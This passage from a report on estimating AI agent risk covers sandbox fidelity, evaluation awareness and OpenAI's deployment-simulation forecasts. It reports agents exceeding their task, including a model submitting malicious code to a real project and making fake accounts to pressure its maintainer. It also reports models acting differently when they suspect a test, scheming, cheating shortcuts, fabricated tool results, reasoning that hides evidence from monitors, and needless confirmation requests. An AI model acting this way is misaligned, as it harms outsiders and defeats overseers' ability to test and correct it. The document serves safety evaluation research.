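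5. It restores the snapshot for every branch and lets the rollout continue to the next branching rule.
6. At the end, a check compares the data with the original and assigns the end state.

The analyst can find a branch's probability by asking the agent repeatedly and counting the outcomes. If the agent submits a faulty script in 2% of the repetitions, that branch has a probability of 2%. When the analyst injects a fault, such as a failed alert, repetition can't show how often it would occur, so the alert's failure rate has to come from another source, like maintenance records.

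Suppose that 2,000 rollouts produce 40 faulty scripts, and the program continues each one 50 times, with random delays before the engineer responds. If 100 of the 2,000 continuations end in permanent loss, the estimated probability of loss is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.001. Four thousand ordinary rollouts would have produced about four losses, with a standard error of about 50% of the estimate. Branching reduces the standard error to about 18% if the losses are spread evenly over the 40 scripts. If two scripts caused all 100 losses, the estimate would rest on two observations, however many continuations the program ran.

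The method works only for things inside the sandbox. The program can restore a database, but it cannot take back an e-mail to a real customer, so the sandbox needs an imitation mail server.

Some auditing tools already branch in this way. In the open-source tool Petri, an AI model called the auditor tests another model and can return a conversation to an earlier point to try something else. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the auditor had 235 turns per audit, the median audit had between five and nine branches, depending on the model under test. These audits do not produce risk figures, because the auditor picks the branches most likely to provoke misbehaviour and assigns them no probabilities.

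A tree of rollouts also doesn't show how often the initiating event occurs. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran 12 agents through 1,072 scenarios, each under two sets of instructions, one trusting and one warning, and recorded every tool call and change of state. In one scenario, an agent handles a building permit whose summary reports that all inspections passed, while the source records show that a fire-safety inspection is still pending. A simulated colleague presses the agent to close the case, and it does so on the third turn. Across all agents and scenarios, AI judges labelled 47.1% of the episodes unsafe on average.

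That figure holds only for scenarios that the researchers designed to tempt an agent, and only for episodes of at most four turns. If an agent gives in to such pressure 47.1% of the time and the pressure arises with one permit in 10,000, the agent wrongly closes about one permit in 21,000. If the pressure arises with one permit in 100, the agent wrongly closes about one in 210. The analyst cannot learn from the sandbox how often the pressure arises, but the office's own records might supply that frequency, just as grid records supply the frequency of a station blackout.

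### From recorded logs to live services

Sandboxes differ greatly in fidelity, meaning how closely they match the real environment in ways that affect the result. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts 40 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, by the kind of environment in which the agent acts. It keeps tests based on recorded logs separate, because no agent acts in them.

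| Environment | What responds to the agent | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded logs | Nothing; a model only judges what another agent did | R-Judge, with 569 records | not counted |
| Imitation by a language model | A model that writes plausible tool responses | ToolEmu | 1 |
| Hand-built tools | Simplified programs written for the test | AgentHarm, with 104 made-up tools | 34 |
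| Containers | Real programs, such as a command line or a browser, in isolation | OpenAgentSafety | 4 |
| Live services | Real websites and online services | WASP | 1 |

Building a dynamic event tree requires restoring the environment at every fork, which is impossible on a live website that other people are using. Containers are therefore usually the most realistic environments in which the method works. Only four of the 40 benchmarks use them.

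A container can also be only partly realistic. The migration would run in a real database program, but the records might be invented, and no customers would place orders while the script was running.

### Failure rates at different levels of fidelity

Li and colleagues conclude that higher-fidelity benchmarks consistently show higher rates of unsafe behaviour for similar risks. Their main example compares OpenAgentSafety, where agents behaved unsafely in 50 to 86% of the tasks that gave them the opportunity, with ToolEmu, where the rate was 23.9%. They warn that tests in simplified environments may therefore produce dangerously optimistic estimates.

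The comparison is weak evidence for an effect of fidelity, because the two benchmarks differ in many other ways. The 23.9% is for the safest agent in ToolEmu, while the other figure is a range. ToolEmu relies on an AI judge, whereas OpenAgentSafety combines one with fixed rules. The tasks and agents also differ. ToolEmu dates from 2024 and OpenAgentSafety from 2026, and newer agents can complete harmful actions that older ones would have failed to carry out. WASP's developers use the term "security by incompetence" for safety that comes from such failures.

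Li and colleagues' own experiment comes closer to a fair comparison, because they ran the same twelve models on two benchmarks for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. On InjecAgent, which has hand-built tools, ten models never fell for the attack, and the other two did so in 2% and 42% of cases. On AgentDojo, which the review classes as containerised, all twelve did worse, with rates from 40% to 100%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 100%. Fidelity alone seems unlikely to explain such a large change, so the attacks or the scoring must account for much of the difference.

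Other evidence suggests the opposite. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a Google study of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero. Small details can also change results greatly. In a benchmark for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the agent's overseers do not share, removing a single tool lowered the rate from 59% to 3%.

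An analyst therefore cannot correct for a sandbox's low fidelity by multiplying its result by a fixed factor. The plant code TRAC posed a similar problem because its error changed direction between small rigs and full scale. Full-size tests exposed that error, but Li and colleagues find that nobody has validated the agent benchmarks against incidents in real use.

### Checking imitation tools against real ones

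*MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows how developers can validate at least the tools. Agents increasingly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside software, to reach personal applications such as workplace chat and calendars. These applications are awkward to test because they hold private data and need a user account, so Wang, Niu and colleagues built imitations of them.

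Annotators first used test accounts to write valid calls to the real services. A language model then altered these calls to make them fail, for example by leaving out a required field, exceeding a limit or combining contradictory settings. The team sent both the valid and the altered calls to the real services and recorded the responses. A language model used these records to write a Python program for each tool. The programs read and update a shared file of users, chats and appointments, so a meeting that the agent creates in one step still exists in the next.

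Wang and colleagues tested the imitations of all 14 tools from Lark, a workplace application, against 50 recorded calls to the real service, 25 that had succeeded and 25 that had failed. A call can also fail in an imitation just because the file lacks the right person or meeting, so they inferred from each record what state the service had been in and loaded that state first.

| Compared with the real service | Built from real calls | Built from documentation only |
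|---|---|---|
| Accepted a valid call | 23 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Rejected an invalid call | 24 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Overall agreement | 94% | 58% |
| Similarity of the response text (1 = identical) | 0.74 to 0.87 | 0.21 to 0.32 |

The imitations built from documentation wrongly rejected about half of the valid calls, mostly because the language model had invented restrictions. For a risk estimate, this is the worse kind of mistake, because a sandbox that refuses a deletion the real service would carry out hides the harm. The wording of error messages also matters, because an agent reads them before deciding what to do next.

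The experiment resembles the separate-effects tests of nuclear engineering and has the same limits. With 50 calls, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate is about 84% to 98%. If a tool gave a wrong result in 6% of calls, independently, 46% of rollouts with ten calls would contain at least one error. Resetting the state before every comparison was the right way to test the programs' logic, but the state isn't reset during a rollout, so an early mistake stays in the file until the run ends. The test also covered only one of the twelve personal services the team imitated.

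### What sandboxes usually leave out

Even a perfect copy of the software would lack most of what surrounds it, usually including other users. In real use, a colleague may be editing the address table while the agent restructures it, or a second agent may be working from the old version. Nine of the 40 benchmarks in Li and colleagues' review test several agents together, but all nine use a restricted set of tools, and none runs in a container or on live services.

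Sandbox tests also miss slow consequences. A migration that mixes up apartment numbers looks successful until parcels go astray weeks later. Agents can change during long use. When an agent's context fills up, its software replaces the older part with a summary, which may omit an instruction such as "ask before deleting anything". Li and colleagues cite real incidents of this, but found no benchmark that tests for it or systematically measures how safety declines over a long period.

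An analyst can speed up the sandbox's clock to make the backups expire, but cannot speed up people. Rollouts rarely include a tired engineer, or a manager who has told everyone to ignore a particular alert. Companies also decide beforehand which passwords an agent receives and who reviews them, and a sandbox treats those decisions as fixed. Oversight can also change what the agent does. In the scheming benchmark, more oversight sometimes raised the rate of scheming, by up to 25%.

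The sandbox's own boundary is the hardest omission to correct, because an agent that crosses it acts on a world that the simulation does not contain. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had given the model internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

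A tree built from those 43 rollouts could have had end states for success and failure on the simulated network, but none for an attack on someone outside the test. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It then restricted internet access and began monitoring the tests in real time before resuming most of them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI says the incident was one of several across the sector in which AI agents did things during tests that their operators had not intended.

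### When the system suspects a test

Water boils the same way in a test rig as in an accident, but an AI system can suspect in any sandbox that it is being tested. The closest parallel to this evaluation awareness in nuclear safety is a control-room crew that knows it is in a simulator.

Its effect on a risk estimate depends on two quantities. Let $q$ be the share of test rollouts in which the system suspects a test and $r$ the share in real use. Let $p_a$ be the probability of failure when it suspects a test and $p_n$ the probability when it does not. If these two probabilities are the same in the sandbox as in real use, then

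$$p_{\text{use}}-p_{\text{test}}=(q-r)\,(p_n-p_a)$$

The error disappears if the system suspects a test equally often in the sandbox and in deployment, or if suspicion does not change its behaviour. Otherwise, a larger test does not reduce the error. A system that always suspects a test in the sandbox, and always behaves well when it does, would pass any number of tests.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presented results from testing models before release. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), states that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), states that in 96% of the episodes in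 one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

That figure would greatly weaken the evidence from the migration. As calculated earlier, 3,000 clean migrations show with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 0.1%. If the agent suspected a test in 96% of them, only about 120 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and 120 clean runs show with the same confidence only that the fault rate is below about 2.5%. Even this assumes that the 120 runs are otherwise typical, when they may be the easiest ones, with little in them to arouse suspicion.

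A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on an online forum, cites Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, in which an AI investigator examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge found that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

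Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

A model can also be wrong to suspect that it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So $r$ is not zero either, and mistaking the real world for a test can be more dangerous than the reverse.

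### Making tests harder to recognise

If tests looked more like real use, $q$ would move closer to $r$. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) asked four models to work as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, and measured whether they would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell the simulation from real use. They distinguish suspicion caused by an unrealistic setting from suspicion caused by the task itself. A better sandbox can remove only the first kind. An agent that unexpectedly finds an unguarded password may suspect a test even on a real company's server.

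In September 2026, Ahlqvist and colleagues tried two ways of making Petri audits more realistic. In these audits, the auditor plays the user and simulates the software around the model under test (the target), including its tools. The team measured realism by giving a separate instance of the target one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and asking which looked more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which it picked the audit, so 50% means it could not tell the two apart.

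Their first technique, critique refinement, uses more computation on each of the auditor's turns. The auditor drafts four versions of its next action. An instance of the target criticises each draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use, and the auditor revises it. Another instance compares each draft with its revision and keeps the more convincing one. After two rounds of this, a knockout tournament selects one of the four remaining drafts, which the auditor uses to continue the audit.

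The other technique, DISH, is for coding tasks. It runs the target inside software that programmers use it in, such as Claude Code, so that the target's instructions and tool descriptions match those of ordinary work. The team tested critique refinement on 149 scenarios and DISH on 24 coding scenarios, 12 of which were rewordings of the other 12.

| Target | Critique refinement: before | after | DISH: before | after |
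|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both techniques helped, and combining them on the coding scenarios helped more, but every win rate was far below 50%. To separate the effect of the setting from that of the task, the team gave the auditor the opening requests from 50 real Claude Code sessions, most of them presumably mundane. With these requests, neither technique alone raised the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, so much of the remaining gap comes from the setting.

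More capable models are harder to convince that a test environment is real. In a separate series of audits, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the unimproved audit as more realistic 66% of the time, compared with 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7. A test environment that is realistic enough for one model may therefore fail with its successor.

The win rate probably overstates awareness, because a target that can spot an audit when asked to compare transcripts may not be thinking about tests during the audit itself. Counting only the suspicions that a model writes down understates awareness, so the team treats the two measures as rough upper and lower bounds. DISH left written suspicion about unchanged, while critique refinement reduced it. Involving the target also lets it influence its own test, although the team saw no sign that any model exploited this.

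Making the audits more realistic changed the behaviour they found. A score for worrying behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell for GPT-5.5. The original audits often gave GPT-5.5 proof of wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody to turn to, and it responded drastically, for example by e-mailing a regulator. The realistic audits rarely created such a situation. Sonnet 4.6 had refused harmful requests when the auditor stated them openly, but more often went along with them when they were part of routine work.

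The team also spent a similar amount of computation on extra branches instead of critique refinement. The most worrying branch was worse than what refinement typically found, but these branches were much less realistic. This is discouraging for a dynamic event tree, because a search that keeps following the branches that go wrong may lead to situations that hardly ever occur in real use. Replaying real conversations, the subject of the next section, avoids much of this problem, and Ahlqvist and colleagues note that such tests arouse suspicion about as rarely as ordinary use does.

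### Suspicion without a change in behaviour

Models' awareness of being evaluated would be harmless if they behaved the same way regardless, and some evidence suggests they do. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use, where agents ran into warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests, but in an experiment, telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference.

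Performance changed substantially when the researchers told the system the correct objective of the test, and it changed substantially in the opposite direction when they told it a wrong one. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. In the formula, $p_a$ therefore varies with what the system believes the test is measuring. A sandbox could also make an agent look more dangerous than it is.

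*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of rollouts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results tentative, since the work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment, chosen because it had shown the largest change before.

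These findings are compatible, because the sentence added in peralice's experiment states both that there is a test and that it concerns behaviour, which is close to naming the objective. Still, the fall for Fable 5.2 is large, and it makes the model look safer. The model also cheated on almost none of the obviously artificial environments in peralice's benchmark, but did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had real flaws.

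An experiment that adds such a sentence can also miss the effect it is looking for. If a model already suspects a test in 96% of episodes, as Mythos 5.2 did in AISI's test, the sentence changes little, because the model is suspicious in most rollouts with or without it. Finding no significant difference then does not establish that $p_n$ equals $p_a$. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a disagreement that has the same source. Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in recreations of the July incident, and Anthropic and AISI differ on whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested.

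Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation may not be real. Good behaviour deserves less trust, but how much less depends on the kind of failure. A faulty migration script is mainly a failure of skill. An agent that suspects a simulation may check its work more carefully, but it cannot write a correct script just by wanting to. Obeying an instruction to stay out of the live database is a choice, which suspicion can change completely. The 3,000 clean migrations are therefore still fairly good evidence about faulty scripts, but as evidence about obedience they may be worth no more than 120.

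## Replaying past conversations and checking the forecasts

A sandbox shows how often an agent gives in to a temptation, but not how often the temptation arises. Records of real use contain that information, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use it called deployment simulation. The researchers take past conversations between users and an older chat model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Because they pick the conversations at random from ordinary traffic, the share of bad replies is also a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in use.

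The team works at OpenAI, so they could repeat the measurement on real traffic after the company released the model. The study is the closest AI counterpart to the blind tests of reactor codes.

### The procedure

A forecast for one model takes five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed identifying details. They keep the conversation up to and including that message, which they call the prefix, and discard the rest.
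2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in a set-up that imitates the live service.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers fix the instructions of a grader, an AI model that labels each reply. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders label real replies by the new model, and the researchers compare the two shares.

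A prefix works like a restart file in a dynamic event tree, since it stores a history from which a new branch can start. But the older model wrote part of that history, and the branch ends after one reply.

### How blind the test was

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 200,000 each came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The team made forecasts for the last three releases, each from the preceding release's conversations. It made those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight, but for GPT-5.4 it publicly registered forecasts for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the others concern honesty, such as inventing the result of a search.

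The team compared its method with two simpler ones. The first used Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing test set of real conversations that had made earlier models misbehave. To turn scores on this set into rates, the team fitted a line for each category through the results of three earlier models. This method covers only nine categories of forbidden content. The second method assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had.

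The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026. It then improved the simulation, with the model already in use, and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The observations covered 12 to 26 March, but nobody on the team looked at them until 21 April. The second forecasts were therefore made after the events but before the team had seen the data, like calculations of a reactor experiment whose organisers are withholding the results. Here, though, the forecasters' employer held the data, so outsiders have to trust that the team had not looked.

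After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes in their inputs. One had handicapped Challenging Prompts. The other was a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which they had entered as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Correcting them weakened the case for the simulation, as the figures that Williams and colleagues give for each stage show:

| Forecasts | Categories won against "no change" | p-value | Categories won against Challenging Prompts | p-value |
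|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Revised, 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Revised, with inputs corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-value is the chance of an advantage at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Williams and colleagues made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the last row as confirmation even where the p-value is below 0.05.

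### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were remarkably good. The table gives a selection, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
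| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple, which nobody could have learned from GPT-5.2's record. But the nine largest errors among the 20 categories were all underestimates. As with the accumulators in BEMUSE, this pattern looks more like a shared error than chance, and underestimating is the dangerous direction.

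In the study's best-known result, the simulation correctly forecast the direction of change 92% of the time for forbidden-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The figure for Challenging Prompts was 54%. Across all tracked categories with changes that large, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

The 92% is 12 cases out of 13, and the 54% is 7 out of 13. The whole difference comes from five cases, three of them about extremism. The old test set had produced no extremism failures for any of the models, so it forecast no change, which counts as wrong. The simulation did give an answer on extremism, which is a point in its favor, but without those three cases the score is 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. If small changes count too, the score is 20 out of 27 against 16 out of 27.

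Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs from the three forecasts. The rates range from about one to several hundred per 100,000, so any method that predicts far more fabricated facts than extremism will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the forecast.

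Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming no change. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change also gives a median error of about 1.5, and its worst error is a factor of 5, compared with 21 for the simulation. Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. But the "no change" assumption was by definition wrong by at least that much in those categories, and nobody knows before a release which ones they will be.

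The formal comparison used a score that measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were correct. Common kinds of misbehaviour have the most influence on such a score. The simulation gained slightly less from its success with false statements about tools than it lost from its failure on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking then decided the overall result.

### Calculator hacking

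Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is when the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues ran their automated audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1 and found that the audit would have exposed this behaviour before release. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, which was fairly common and already known to the researchers.

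The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, a sixth of GPT-5.2's rate. The observed rate was 35.2, three times GPT-5.2's. A company that relied on the forecast would have wrongly considered the problem nearly solved.

### Errors from the environment and from the sample

A forecast can fail because the new model's users send different messages from the old model's users, or because the simulated set-up differs from the live service. To separate the two, the team ran a third simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to prefixes from its own real conversations. Write $r(5.4\to5.2)$ for the rate when GPT-5.4 replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, $r(5.4\to5.4)$ for the rate on its own, and $r(5.4)$ for the rate in real use. Then

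$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first factor on the right changes only the conversations, and the second changes only the environment. The two can partly cancel, but the environment dominated in the categories with the worst errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error on calculator hacking.

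Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that ran the model differently from the live service, a problem they say they have since fixed. That difference could plausibly matter for a habit of misusing a browser. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the next model, gives another possible cause. The software that removes personal details from conversations may make some replies look like fabrications when they are not.

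The environment error is a model discrepancy that, unlike most, the forecaster can measure in advance by simulating the model already in use. A simulation of GPT-5.2 gave 37.6 harassing replies per 100,000, while the real rate was 56.0. Scaling the forecast for GPT-5.4 up by the same ratio gives about 54 instead of 36.5, much closer to the observed 63.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly compares one simulation with another rather than with real traffic, and puts the median environment error at a factor of 1.2. Scaling assumes that the discrepancy is the same for both models, which may not hold when the new model has learned a new way to use a tool. Scaling would also have made the forecast for GPT-5.4 worse in some other categories, such as non-violent crime.

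By the time of the GPT-5.6 card in July 2026, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5. A team that rebuilds its simulator between the forecast and the check has a better simulator but no track record for it. So far, the GPT-5.4 forecasts are the only blind ones with published results.

Conversations also change over time. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one release than between releases, partly because OpenAI adjusted the models' instructions after releasing them. Williams and colleagues conclude that they should probably have sampled only the most recent conversations.

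### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm being forecast. The team therefore had a second AI model imitate the tools, as some sandboxes do, and gave it the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. If a command needed nothing from outside the copied code, the second model could run it there and return the real result.

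The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. A judge model saw one real and one simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4's simulated rates of misbehaviour were also close to its real ones.

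The 49.5% shows only that this particular judge could not tell the difference. Over eight rounds, the team alternately improved the simulator and the judge's instructions, a small example of what Lewis called maturing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has since reported a weaker result for a simulation given the same kind of test, in which a newer judge took the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time.

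That simulation covered 54,218 coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Serious misbehaviour means something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The gap is too large to be chance, but some of it could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The monitor judged each run from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. OpenAI presents the result as one signal about use within the company, where tasks differ from those of its customers.

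### Whether the model notices

A model should have little reason to suspect that a replayed conversation is a test, because the user's messages are real. To check this, the team asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. They labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, along with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file with a name like "solution.py" made the conventional tests recognizable. Reasoning about graders or oversight appeared in 0.12% of real replies and in 0.84% to 76% of replies in conventional tests. On all three of the team's measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

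The remaining difference may arise because simulated chats seem less suspicious to models than real ones. A reply in the forum thread *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains that models become suspicious when a tool fails or a file has changed since they last read it. These events happen in real use too, and the reply suggests that they happen less often in simulated chats.

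The advantage has shrunk for agents. In the September simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. The comparison is imperfect because several models had done the original work. Among tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated suspicion of a test does not explain Astra's better record.

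### Outside checks

No independent group appears to have replicated the study, and none could repeat it exactly because the conversations are private. Public comment has mostly repeated the headline figures. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% without mentioning that it represents 13 cases.

The best substitute for private data so far is WildChat, a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting them be published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent conversations. They were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

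*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. Replaying old conversations with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at about the real rate, although the behavior did not exist when users had those conversations. But the errors were large. 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the true rate, and errors in the six categories most closely related to agents were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. This is unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the conversations contain at most two user messages.

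Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often a judge model found fault with their replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an auditing tool that uses invented scenarios, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. The judge was an OpenAI model, and they acknowledge that it may favour OpenAI's models. They are also unsure what the agreement means, because Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults rather than the rare, serious ones the tool was built to provoke.

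### What the method cannot see

The forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. They exclude temporary chats, business accounts, programs that call the model directly, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data. Someone planning a crime seems more likely than most users to choose a temporary chat.

Graders can err as well. On 21 transcripts that people had labelled as serious misbehaviour by coding agents, OpenAI's monitor caught 97.6% in repeated trials, but on 63 borderline ones it caught only 69%. Comparing forecasts with later observations does not expose such errors, because the same grader makes both measurements. If it misses half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast still looks accurate. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 50,000 would add 2 per 100,000 to the measured rate, nearly half of GPT-5.4's observed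 rate for extremism.

According to OpenAI, the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 contains one case on average and none 37% of the time. New kinds of misbehaviour must be more common than that for the audit to find them. The team assumed that the audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. A sample is nearly sure to contain ten cases if about 20 are expected, and 20 in 700,000 is roughly 0.003%. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4, but this result rules out only unknown misbehaviour above that rate, and only if the team's assumption holds.

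A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose the failure occurs only in the riskiest 1% of conversations, once in every 100,000 of those. If that 1% makes up half of a sample of a million, researchers can expect five cases instead of 0.1. They then count each as 0.02 of a case when they calculate the overall rate. This works only if someone can tell which conversations are risky. It also cannot reveal a failure that depends on an ability the old model lacked, because no past conversation calls for that ability. OpenAI presents the method as a complement to deliberate attempts to provoke failures.

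### From single replies to branching sequences

Deployment simulation supplies only the probabilities at the first fork of a dynamic event tree, but that would be useful for the database migration. A company could replay its past requests with a new agent in place of the old one, each with a copy of the database from that day, and count the faulty scripts the new agent writes. The sample would include very old databases in their true proportion, even if nobody had thought of them. One agent turn can include hundreds of tool calls, so the replay would cover everything up to the end of the agent's work. Information about the engineer's response and the last backup would still have to come from elsewhere.

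To continue a replayed conversation past the new model's first reply, someone or something has to play the user. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI already runs longer conversations with simulated users to test replies about mental health and self-harm, but it makes those users deliberately difficult, so the results are not forecasts. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates of how often single replies are bad. A sequence of replies, however, depends much more on what the user does next. Graders now label whether a reply breaks a rule, but to produce a risk figure they would need to label an end state, such as whether the user acted on the bad advice and what harm resulted.

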